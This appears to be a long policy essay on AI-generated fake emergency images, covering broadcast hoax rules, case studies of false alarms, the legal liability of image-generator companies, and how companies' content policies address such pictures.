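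American law is much stricter about emergency alert tones. According to an FCC notice, nobody may transmit the tones or an imitation of them except in a real alert, an authorized test or certain public service announcements. Prosecuting a violation doesn't require proof that harm was foreseeable or occurred. The difference makes sense because the only use of an alert tone is to make people act at once, while a story about a disaster has many uses. The nearest equivalent among pictures is probably a fake screenshot of a city's disaster alert.

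### Telling the audience it is fiction

The FCC presumes that a program poses no foreseeable harm if the station airs a disclaimer that clearly describes the program as fiction and presents it "in a way that is reasonable under the circumstances." As an example, the 1992 order suggests disclaimers at the beginning and end of the program and at least every 15 minutes in between. Fiction that nobody could reasonably mistake for a news report doesn't need a disclaimer.

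In its 1991 draft, the FCC said only that it would not treat a warning as proof that the station had expected harm, since that would discourage stations from giving warnings. The final rule goes further by counting disclaimers in the station's favor.

The 15-minute interval is meant to help people who tune in late. CBS announced four times that *The War of the Worlds* was a drama, but surveys found that 40 to 50 percent of the audience had missed the start, and the first reminder came about 40 minutes in. Someone who joined after ten minutes had to wait half an hour for it. With a disclaimer every 15 minutes, a latecomer would wait seven or eight minutes on average, and many people could still call the police in that time.

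Welles's show would not clearly break the rule today. In a consumer sheet archived in 2004, the FCC repeated the story of the 1938 panic and told readers that "this type of broadcast is against the law." This overstates the rule. The show's announcements were too far apart to match the FCC's example, but the example is not a fixed requirement, and an invasion from Mars is hard to believe. In 1985, the FCC had said only that airing such a program with no announcements might violate its policies.

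A disclaimer given only once can fail badly. In March 2010 the Georgian television station Imedi aired a half-hour simulated newscast in which Russian tanks were advancing on the capital. A presenter introduced it as a simulation, but nothing on the screen repeated this, and many viewers missed the introduction. Mobile networks became overloaded and calls to the emergency services surged. Russia had invaded Georgia less than two years earlier, so viewers had good reason to think it might be happening again.

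### What makes a response likely

The hoaxes described so far suggest that five features make a false emergency likely to draw a response: a named real place, a present or recent time, a danger that somebody must act on, the look of an amateur photograph, and a real event already under way. Believability alone does not predict whether anyone will send out a crew.

A place matters because rescuers need somewhere to go. The Daejeon searchers could move to Sajung-dong because they could identify the junction in the picture, which they could not have done if it had shown the wolf on an anonymous street. Time matters because a flood that happened last year no longer needs rescue boats. A user can easily add both in a caption, so a picture without them is not necessarily safe. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that some generators can now look up real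 landmarks and signs on the web and put them into an invented scene.

The third feature separates fakes that only spread from fakes that also take up emergency services' time. On February 2, 2026, a bridge under construction in Jiangsu province, China, collapsed and killed five people. The next day someone posted a clip that supposedly showed the collapse, and it drew more than 10,000 likes and 3,200 reposts. Annie Lab's *False* (2026), a fact-check, concluded that the clip was probably AI-generated from a photograph taken during construction. A television station in Inner Mongolia used parts of it in a news segment. But rescuers already knew about the collapse, and the clip gave them nothing new to respond to.

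The number of viewers is not a reliable guide to foreseeable harm either. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), a study of 112 fact-checked items, mentions a fake announcement that a Conservative member of parliament was defecting to a rival party. It had only about 2,000 views but came up at Prime Minister's Questions. Similarly, a fake emergency image can cause harm even when its only viewer is an emergency worker on duty.

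The evidence for the amateur look is the weakest. Bystanders with phones take most early pictures of emergencies, so people expect blur and bad framing, which also help hide a generator's mistakes. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), the examples that nearly all participants recognized as AI included a portrait, a posed group and a full-body picture. This is consistent with polished, posed images being easier to recognize as AI, but a few of the easiest examples cannot show that candid images fool more people.

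After a real event, a hoaxer doesn't have to invent the context for a fake. The picture of the damaged railway bridge in Lancaster appeared shortly after a minor earthquake in the area. In July 2026, Chinese authorities detained four people and penalized 23 others over AI-made flood pictures and videos that disrupted emergency work in several provinces, according to the OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026), a machine-written summary.

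The table shows how two of the features apply to six fakes, all of which named or showed a real place and presented the scene as current.

| Fake | Was there a danger to act on? | Was a real event under way? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf at a junction, Daejeon | Yes | Yes, a wolf had escaped | Search moved, alert sent to residents |
| Damaged railway bridge, Lancaster | Yes | Yes, an earthquake | Trains stopped |
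| Crocodile, Pandan Reservoir | Yes | No | Search, water sports halted |
| Burning school, Soweto | Yes | No | Fire crews sent |
| Bridge collapse clip, Jiangsu | No, it had already fallen | Yes | Shown on television |
| Glass bridge collapse, Zhangjiajie | Yes | No | Went viral, alarmed the public |

Whether a fake shows a danger people could act on seems to matter more than whether it involves a real event. The last row is an exception. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Zhangjiajie Glass Bridge Collapse Causes Public Panic* (2026) describes widespread alarm over a famous tourist attraction but mentions no rescue operation. Perhaps officials could check the bridge at once because staff work there.

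Six cases are weak evidence, especially since most of them made the news because they caused trouble. Nobody has counted the pictures with the same features that fooled no one. Wu and colleagues say the same of their own larger collection, where the cases suggest that local detail and urgent captions make a fake more credible but do not measure the effect.

### Would people believe the picture?

Experiments can at least measure whether people recognize fakes. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the first frame of real videos of wars, disasters and other crises and had nine video generators generate a continuation. The Jiangsu clip was probably made in a similar way. Twenty reviewers then judged the clips without knowing which were real.

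Reviewers correctly labeled the generated clips in 60.3% of judgments, but only 40.7% for Seedance 2.0, the generator that fooled them most. About one in 25 of the fakes (633 of roughly 16,000) fooled five out of five reviewers. So a hoaxer who makes 25 clips and picks the best one might expect to get a very convincing fake.

Studies of how well people recognize AI-generated still images give a wide range of results. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* recognized 76% of AI images on average, with rates for individual images ranging from 32% to 99%. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult pictures and found an accuracy of 54%, barely better than guessing. Those pictures were mostly simple portraits, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would recognize fake images of floods.

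All these studies probably overestimate how well the public spots fakes, because the participants knew that some of the pictures were fake. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 17 radiologists looked at X-rays, half of them made by AI. Only 41% noticed anything artificial before the researchers told them. Afterwards, they sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy. Those two figures measure different things, but they suggest that people often miss fakes because they aren't looking for them, and someone who sees a picture of a burning school has more urgent things to think about than whether it is real.

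Officials cannot solve this by being suspicious, because Liang's reviewers also labeled real crisis clips as generated in 22.8% of judgments. If one in ten clips reaching an emergency control room were fake, and staff judged them as accurately as the reviewers did, they would reject about 60 of the 100 fakes and 205 of the 900 real clips in every 1,000. More than three-quarters of the rejected clips would show real emergencies. A hoaxer can therefore foresee that officials will send a crew to check.

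### Foreseeable to whom?

The FCC's standard is based on what one station could expect from one broadcast. By that standard, a single user of an image generator could often expect that a picture would probably cause no harm. Suppose that one in 10,000 realistic pictures of a local emergency leads to a crew being sent out. Someone who makes one such picture for fun could not expect this with any degree of certainty.

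If the company's generator makes 100,000 such pictures a month, the company should expect about ten false alarms, and the chance of a month with none is about one in 22,000. The company can therefore be nearly certain that some pictures will cause harm, although it cannot tell which ones and no individual user can foresee the harm. Foreseeability alone cannot settle what the company should refuse, because the FCC's test has no step for weighing those ten false alarms against the other 99,990 pictures.

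### A picture without its caption

Disclaimers work in broadcasting because the station decides when to repeat them, and everyone watching at that moment sees them. Someone who posts a picture controls only the first post, and others can share it without the disclaimer.

In November 2024 a Chinese user posted a short video of images and disclosed that they were AI-generated. When a deadly earthquake struck Tibet in January 2025, other people circulated the images as scenes from the disaster. According to Newsgd, a news site in Guangdong province, police confirmed that the images were AI-generated and traced them to the original post, which had nothing to do with an earthquake. The original disclosure was roughly what the FCC asks of a station, but nobody who saw the images in January could have known about it.

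If the FCC's test applied to pictures, it would be hard to call a caption "reasonable under the circumstances" when anyone can remove it by saving the file. A notice inside the picture lasts longer, though people can crop it out. Hidden watermarks might work better, depending on who checks for them.

A disclaimer's wording also matters. Chinese authorities detained the publisher of a fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing even though his post was labeled as AI-generated, as Wu and colleagues report. That label describes how the video was made, so a viewer could still take the video for an AI reconstruction of a real collapse. The FCC's presumption requires a disclaimer that presents the program as fiction. "This bridge has not collapsed" would meet that standard and would be more useful than "made with AI" to a resident deciding whether to drive across the bridge.

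## Who pays for a false alarm, and can the toolmaker be liable?

### The bridge in Lancaster

A 3.3 magnitude earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District, in northwest England, on the night of December 3, 2025. Nobody reported damage, but a picture soon spread on social media that appeared to show Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, with part of its wall missing and debris on the ground. Network Rail, the public body that runs Britain's tracks, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately suspended all trains over the bridge so that engineers could inspect it, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025).

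The bridge was intact, and the line reopened after about an hour and a half. The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*. Carlisle Bridge carries the main line between London and Glasgow, so the delays spread well beyond Lancaster.

Nobody has publicly established who made the picture. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) attributed it to a prankster who took advantage of the earthquake. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS's note *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) described the picture's origin as unverified and the use of AI as only suspected. It also said that nobody had opened a formal investigation, and no outlet seems to have reported one since.

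A member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to respond to such pictures and to prevent them from stopping trains. The answer from Lord Hendy, the rail minister, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), dealt almost entirely with the response. He said Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. Staff slow or stop the trains and send someone to look, while colleagues check the report against information from drivers, security cameras and sensors on the structure.

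Running these checks at the same time makes sense because a camera may show within minutes that a bridge is safe, while a team needs time to get there, especially after midnight. Hendy did not say which check cleared Carlisle Bridge. If it was the engineers' visit, a better camera might have shortened the closure. The closure is easy to defend, since the alternative was to send a train over a bridge that might have had a hole in it.

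### What a false alarm costs

Network Rail complained of an unnecessary delay "at a cost to the taxpayer," but neither it nor the minister gave a figure. Even full accounts would have left out much of the harm, because they record only the money spent. A false alarm can also delay help to other people, put people in danger and make them slower to believe the next alarm.

Even the financial cost of a false alarm is hard to calculate. Fuel, overtime and hired specialists, such as the crocodile tracker at Pandan Reservoir, are clearly extra costs, but ordinary wages are not, because the city would have paid the crew anyway. A bill that includes wages can be several times larger than one that doesn't, so sums from different cases are only roughly comparable.

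A fake emergency picture does far more harm during a real disaster, because the crew it draws away is more likely to be needed elsewhere. Suppose a fire station gets a real call every eight hours on average, at random times, and a fake picture takes its only crew away for an hour. The chance of a real call during that hour is about 12%. During a flood, when real calls might arrive every half hour, it is about 86%.

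False alarms can also kill. In December 2017 Tyler Barriss, a swatter in Los Angeles, told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding hostages at a local address. Andrew Finch, who lived there and had no part in the dispute behind the call, came to his door and an officer shot him dead. Emergency crews also face some danger on any run because they drive fast through traffic.

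People often describe lost trust as the most serious harm from false alarms, because the public might ignore a real warning after several false ones. The evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed, and most of it concerns weather. In laboratory experiments in the 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz found that people who had been warned of an electric shock that never came showed less fear at the next warning. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes and found that more people died where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

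Other researchers found little or no effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) asked coastal residents of South Carolina about two hurricanes that had missed them in 1996, and found that the earlier false alarms mattered little when people decided whether to leave. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false tornado warnings did not predict whether people there took shelter. Residents also had a poor idea of the rate.

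People seem to forgive forecasters' honest mistakes fairly easily. A hoax is different because the falsehood comes from a stranger, and whoever feels deceived may start to distrust strangers rather than official warnings. The concern would then be dispatchers, since one who has been fooled by a fake photograph of a bridge may hesitate over the next real one. No study seems to have measured this.

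### Sending the hoaxer the bill

In the United States, a city that sends out its fire department usually cannot make the person who caused the emergency pay for the response unless a law allows it. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), tank cars of liquefied gas had derailed in Flagstaff, Arizona, and the city wanted the railway to pay for the evacuation. Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, held that the public as a whole pays for such services and that legislatures can change this.

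The federal hoax statute, section 1038, provides two ways to recover the cost of responding to some hoaxes, and FindLaw reproduces both. Subsection (b) allows "any party" that spent money on an emergency or investigative response to sue the hoaxer, even if prosecutors never bring a case. A private railway could use it to recover the cost of its inspectors but not ticket refunds, because the subsection covers only the expenses of responding.

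Subsection (c) requires convicted offenders to repay state and local governments and nonprofit fire and rescue organizations. If a judge orders several offenders to repay the same costs, each owes the full amount until somebody pays it. So if one of two hoaxers has no money, the other must pay everything.

Both subsections cover only hoaxes about the listed federal crimes, not about earthquake damage, so an American railway in Network Rail's position would need a state law to recover its costs. California's Penal Code makes anyone convicted over a false emergency report liable for the reasonable cost of the response. Virginia lets local governments recover what they spend on bomb hoaxes and malicious fire alarms.

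Courts in England and Wales can order convicted offenders to compensate anyone who suffered a loss, but must take the offender's means into account. They could not do this in Lancaster, where there was nobody to convict. South Korea's government can sue hoaxers for damages, and did so in 2023 after a man posted online that he would kill women at a Seoul subway station. The Justice Ministry claimed about 43.7 million won, roughly $33,000, for overtime, fuel and other costs of sending some 700 police officers. The government could presumably bring a similar claim over the Daejeon wolf.

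The sums vary widely in other cases. In 2014 police in Long Beach, New York, put the cost of one swatting call at about $100,000, after more than 60 officers went to the home of a teenager who had apparently beaten the caller in a video game. Carlee Russell, who faked her own kidnapping in Alabama in 2023, had to repay just under $18,000. In 2018 an Israeli court fined Michael Kadar 60,000 shekels, about $16,000, and sentenced him to ten years in prison for some 2,000 hoax threats, many of them bomb threats to Jewish community centers and airlines. The largest sum was the $5 million that Wichita agreed to pay in 2023 to settle the lawsuit Andrew Finch's family brought over his death.

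The city paid that settlement, and Barriss went to prison for 20 years. Hoaxers are often young or poor, and a person like Ye Lin, the landscaper in Singapore, would probably never have repaid the full cost of a two-day crocodile hunt. An AI company could easily pay, which is one reason to ask whether the law can make it pay.

### Did the company help the hoaxer?

A civil claim under Section 1038 would fail against the company, because the company does not intend to convey false information when its model draws a ruined bridge. A claimant would have to argue instead that the company helped the hoaxer.

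*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) makes it difficult to hold a toolmaker liable. An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting terrorism. The family argued that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and had done too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. The platforms had treated the Islamic State like a billion other users. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* quotes the ruling's description of their recommendation software as "agnostic" about content.

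An image generator contributes more to a hoax than a platform does, because it makes the image that deceives people. But *Taamneh* also requires a close link between the helper and the particular wrong. Knowing that a few unidentified users will commit hoaxes is usually not enough to make a company liable. The claim against the company would be stronger if police had warned it about one user and it had kept serving him, or if the user had told the model what he was doing. Ye Lin's second request to Gemini may have come close to the latter.

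It is unclear whether a company knows what its model has read. This came up in *Bouck v. Meta*, a lawsuit by people who lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. They accused Meta of aiding the fraud. Meta answered that software had reviewed the advertisements and no employee had seen them. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg called this answer "confounding," because Meta had chosen to use the software. In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the judge for treating a hard question superficially. His criticism is fair, because if everything a model reads counts as company knowledge, *Taamneh* would protect AI companies much less than it protects a social network.

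### Is the picture the company's own content?

American internet companies usually begin their defense with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider." But the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company that helps create it can be one too.

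Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, explains that if someone makes a fake with another company's AI tool and posts it on X, X has a strong claim to immunity because the content came from somebody else, while the toolmaker has a weaker one. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, told The Washington Post in 2023 that the law would not be a defense when ChatGPT creates illegal content, according to Reason.

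Companies can reply that they offer a neutral tool. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied a website immunity for questions that pushed its users into illegal discrimination, but kept the immunity for an open comment box where users could write whatever they liked. An image generator's text box, which accepts any request, looks rather like that comment box. The user also makes the claim that the scene is real, which is what makes a fake unlawful. But the comment box only displayed what people typed, while a generator turns "damage the bridge" into a particular hole, with rubble and shadows that the user never described.

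*Bouck* raised a similar problem, because the scammers had allegedly used Meta's AI tool to turn their message into finished advertisements. Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the false language without them, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, a companion case decided the same day, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's software had spread the scammers' advertisements to more people, and Section 230 protected the company.

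*Bouck* is the closest American ruling to a lawsuit over a fake emergency image, but it is weak support for one. In that ruling, the judge assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. In June he dismissed the case because a federal law on securities lawsuits barred the state-law claims. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta made the false statements, which made theirs a securities case. Even when Section 230 doesn't protect a company, a claimant still has to prove that the company broke a law.

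Denying companies this defense could discourage useful tools, and it is reasonable to doubt whether a developer should be liable for pictures it could not have predicted. But allowing the defense could leave nobody liable for them. Eugene Volokh warned that immunity for a chatbot's libels would "completely cut off any recourse" for the victims, Reason reports. Fake emergency images are a little different because a user has usually told the lie and the police may find him, though in Lancaster they have not.

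### The German ruling on Google's summaries

In May 2026, a German court went further than any American one. LG München I (2026) concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. When people searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam," which Google's own autocomplete suggested, the overview linked the publisher to unrelated companies and described it as a scam that lured customers into subscription traps.

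The court held Google responsible for the results because only Google controls the AI and its algorithms. It rejected Google's argument that the company was only displaying other people's information, because the overview reworded its sources and made claims that appeared in none of them. Google could also have checked the overview against the linked pages. The court added that if it treated Google as only an intermediary, the publisher might have nobody to sue, since none of the linked websites had made the false claims.

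Google's lawyers also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that people who read only the overview are entitled to take it as a complete statement, as they are with a headline. An American judge gave more weight to warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), where ChatGPT had falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

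The Munich ruling is an interim order that forbids Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awards no damages, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view in a trademark and unfair competition case. It reasoned that users understand an overview as a summary of other websites, as Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains. Germany's highest civil court may settle the matter, because judges in Hamm have allowed an appeal to it in a related case, according to Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

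The Munich reasoning does not carry over easily to a picture of a ruined bridge. Google's overview presented its claims to the reader as true, whereas the user of an image generator knows the picture is false and then deceives someone else with it. The reasoning would fit much better if a dispatcher asked a chatbot whether the bridge picture was genuine and it wrongly answered yes, because the company's own answer would then go directly to the person who relied on it. Villanueva thinks American consumer protection law, which forbids misleading product design, may suit such cases better than Section 230.

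### Carelessness and defective products

A claimant could also argue that the company was careless, or that its generator was defective because it lacked a safeguard. Most false alarms cause only financial loss, so either claim would fail before a court decided whether the company was careless or the generator defective. Courts in England and the United States rarely let people recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

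*Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973) is the standard English example. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on it, but not the lost profit on four more batches it could not melt while the power was off. Network Rail's loss resembles the lost profit on those four batches. The bridge was undamaged and no passenger was hurt, so Network Rail probably could not have recovered the cost of the delays from a merely careless company, even if the delays were easy to foresee.

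A firefighter injured in a crash on the way to a fake fire would not face this obstacle, but he would still have to persuade a court that the hoaxer's deliberate lie did not relieve the company of responsibility. American courts have shown some willingness to treat AI as a product. In May 2025 a Florida federal judge allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the design of its app after her son's suicide. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

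A new European Union directive treats software as a product and will make manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so a railway company or a fire department could not use it to recover the cost of a false alarm.

Legislatures can also impose duties on toolmakers. Minnesota has banned technology that "nudifies" people in pictures, and in September 2026 a federal judge refused a request to block the ban from xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. A similar law on fake emergencies would be harder to write, because a realistic picture of a ruined bridge may have a legitimate use, such as in a film.

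### Who can prevent a hoax most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This gives that party a reason to take precautions and minimizes the total cost of accidents and precautions. For a fake emergency image, that party could be the user who makes it, the company whose generator produces it, or the emergency service that responds.

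A user can prevent a false alarm with almost no effort. Ye Lin only had to admit that the crocodile was a joke. He also knew the picture was false, while PUB and Google's staff did not. Fairness also supports making the user pay, and in xAI's view so does its contract. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. At the same time, women depicted in sexual deepfakes made by Grok users were suing xAI itself. But the threat of a bill deters only people who expect to be caught and have something to lose.

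The company has the money to pay, and it can spread the cost over all its users. In the earlier illustration, a generator's 100,000 realistic pictures a month led to ten false alarms a month. If each alarm costs $10,000, the total is $100,000 a month, or $1 a picture. If one alarm in 1,000 also led to a death and a $5 million settlement like Wichita's, the average cost would rise to $1.50 a picture.

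On these numbers, a safeguard that prevented half the alarms would be worth having if it cost less than 50 to 75 cents a picture. Adding a mark to a file costs far less, but the mark would prevent alarms only if it worked in practice. The harm from refusing a picture is mainly what an honest user loses, which is much harder to put in dollars. Making the company pay for every false alarm would push it to refuse too many requests, because it would pay for each hoax but not for what a teacher loses by going without a picture.

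Emergency services can catch fakes that no generator company could have stopped, including old photographs with false captions and pictures from models that people run on their own computers. A camera on a bridge can help them check a report of damage, and it is also useful when the damage is real. But a service that checks too long may let someone die, and it can't stop people from sending false reports. In practice, emergency services already pay for false alarms. There is some sense in leaving them with part of the bill, because they would have less reason to buy cameras if the law always reimbursed them.

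Strict liability for companies that make image generators would fall mainly on the careful ones. A claimant must prove which generator made the picture, which is easiest when the company has marked its images and kept records. A company that did neither would be hard to identify. A legislature could excuse companies that mark their pictures and help police trace the user, and hold liable only those that do neither. Someone would still have to find out where an unmarked picture came from, and a year after the trains stopped in Lancaster, nobody seems to have identified the generator used there.

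## What do companies' rules for image generators say today?

Courts will seldom make the company behind a generator pay for a false alarm, so AI companies mostly decide for themselves which fake emergency images their models will make. They publish two kinds of rules. A use policy is part of the contract with the user and lists what the user must not do. Output guidelines describe what the model should not produce. According to Google's *Our approach*, the company trains its Gemini model to follow a narrow set of output guidelines, while a separate Prohibited Use Policy also governs the service.

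A use policy can forbid things a user might do later, but a model has to apply an output guideline at the time of the request, using only the information available to it.

The use policies of OpenAI, Google, xAI, Midjourney and Adobe don't mention fake emergencies. A fake emergency image breaks them only if it counts as something they do prohibit, such as deception or fabricated evidence. Google's output guidelines come closest to a direct rule.

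### Erroneous disaster alerts

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out factually inaccurate outputs that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. One of the two examples is incorrect information that puts people in physical danger, "such as erroneous disaster alerts or inaccurate news about ongoing violence."

Google probably wrote this rule with chatbot mistakes in mind, since the other example is medical information that contradicts the scientific consensus. But Google does not limit the rule to text or accidental errors, so it could cover any false picture that endangers people, including one the user asked for, such as a picture of a burst dam. A fake screenshot of a city's disaster alert would fit the rule well. The crocodile that Ye Lin added to his photograph of Pandan Reservoir is a doubtful case, because it wasted two days of other people's time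 without putting anyone in obvious danger.

Google's rule resembles the American broadcast hoax rule but has a lower threshold. Google asks whether an output "could" cause harm, the word that the FCC replaced with "will" in 1992 to protect radio drama. A low threshold is easier for a company to defend than for the FCC, because a wrong refusal deprives a user of one picture, while a wrong FCC ruling could lead to a large fine for a station.

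OpenAI also relies on foreseeable harm in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes harm minimization as keeping to firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

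A general value leaves a lot to the model's judgment, so the examples beside it matter. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A more useful example would have been a request to add a wolf to a photograph of a street in a city that is hunting for one.

### Rules about what the picture shows

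Google tells Gemini not to depict sensational or gratuitous violence, "whether real or fictional." Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* ban gore and define it broadly enough to include severed limbs, pestilence and pictures of someone being shot or bombed. A model can apply these rules reasonably well, because everything it needs is in the request or the finished picture.

Rules against gore have little to do with false alarms, though. The pictures of the wolf in Daejeon, the railway bridge in Lancaster, the crocodile in Singapore and the stranger on the couch in Maryland all sent people out to respond, and none showed any blood. A rule against gore would have allowed all of them, but it would have blocked a history teacher's request for a realistic picture of an air raid.

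OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, come closer. They bar users from using a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity." That wording would fit a fake emergency image well, since it concerns whether viewers could take the image for real, not why someone made it. But the rule protects only people, and OpenAI has no equivalent for a bridge or a school.

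### Rules about intent and use

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists five kinds of misleading activity. Four apply only if the user acts "in order to deceive." One of these is claiming that a person alone created something that AI generated. A user who posts an AI-generated image of a flood with the words "I just took this" would break that rule if he meant people to believe him. The fifth kind covers fraud, scams "or other deceptive actions." It doesn't mention intent separately but probably implies it.

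Midjourney bans generating images to spread misinformation or to deceive anyone. Its rule for the Editor, a tool for altering existing pictures, is stricter and bans creating images that "might deceive." Taken literally, that would forbid every fake emergency image made with the Editor, including one for a film.

Other rules concern what the user does with the picture. OpenAI does not allow people to use its services for deceit, fraud or impersonation. xAI, which now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, forbids users from fabricating or materially misrepresenting "evidence, or other information" (SpaceXSI, 2026). Every invented scene is fabricated information in some sense, so the company presumably does not enforce this rule literally.

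Adobe (2026) forbids users of its AI features from spreading deceptive content that "could lead to real-world harm." This is the rule most like a criminal hoax law, because it applies only when the user spreads the picture and doing so could cause harm. A person who used Adobe's software to make a picture of a burning school and kept it on a laptop would break neither this rule nor the laws described earlier.

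Companies' rules on impersonating news organizations differ. Google bans impersonating "an individual" and xAI bans impersonating "a real person," so neither rule clearly covers forging a newspaper's front page. Adobe bans impersonating "other people or entities." OpenAI bans impersonation without specifying of whom.

The table sorts these rules by the test they use. The last column lists the information a model would need to apply each rule before making a picture.

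| Company | Rule | Test | What the model would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No sensational or gratuitous violence | What the picture shows | The request or the picture |
| Midjourney | No gore | What the picture shows | The request or the picture |
| OpenAI | No confusingly realistic likeness without consent | What the picture shows | Also whether the person agreed |
| Google | No passing off AI content as human-made in order to deceive | What the user intends | The user's purpose |
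| Midjourney | No images made to deceive | What the user intends | The user's purpose |
| OpenAI | No deceit, fraud or impersonation | How the user will use it | What the user does afterwards |
| SpaceXSI | No fabricated evidence or other information | How the user will use it | What the user does afterwards |
| Adobe | No spreading of deceptive content that could do real harm | Use and harm | Who will see it and what they might do |
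| Google | No inaccurate output that could endanger people | What harm follows | The place, the time and the news |

### Exceptions for satire, art and teaching

Google is the only one of the five whose use policy has a general exception for art and teaching. Google says it "may" allow otherwise forbidden uses for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, so users have no right to an exception. It also considers such purposes when it evaluates Gemini's outputs.

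None of the five use policies mentions satire. Christopher Kohls, whose mock Kamala Harris advertisement led a court to strike down most of a California law, could therefore make that ad with an OpenAI tool only if viewers would not be confused about whose voice it was. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for approved partners, but a lone satirist is unlikely to get one.

If a company's rules make no exception for good motives, having one may not protect a user from a ban. In 2023 Midjourney banned the video editor Justin Brown after he made realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their spouses. He had called the series "AI will revolutionize the blackmail industry" and said he wanted to draw attention to misinformation, according to Harrison Dupré in *Guy Banned by Midjourney for Generating Images of Politicians Cheating*. The pictures had to be convincing to work as a warning, which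 also meant they could harm the politicians.

An internal Meta document that Reuters obtained in 2025 let the company's chatbot produce false content if the chatbot explicitly acknowledged that the content was untrue, according to *Meta ai rules chatbots romantic minors*, a copy of an article from The Verge. Meta told Reuters that it was revising the document, as Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* reported, so the rule may no longer apply.

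Only the user sees an acknowledgment in the chat, and the user already knows that a generated fire is not real. The acknowledgment would have to be in the picture for the fire service to see it.

### What a model can do with a rule about use

OpenAI's ban on deceit covers the man in Daejeon if he presented the picture of the wolf to his colleagues as real. But he would have done so after ChatGPT made the picture, so a rule telling the model only to avoid assisting deceit would not have applied to his request.

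The problem is worse when another business builds an app on a company's models. In an older version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) noted that its model cannot determine in such cases whether there is a separate end user, or what that person sees. An app for training fire crews and an app for fooling relatives could send the same request for an image of a smoky kitchen.

Companies can approximate a rule about how people use images by checking at several points. In March 2025, OpenAI described three checks in the system card (a report on a model's risks and safeguards) for the image generator in GPT-4o. The chat model could decline the request. If it didn't, software could block the text or an uploaded picture, and a further check could block the finished image before the user saw it. None of these checks covered what the user did with the file afterward. OpenAI has since replaced that generator,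 most recently with ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026.

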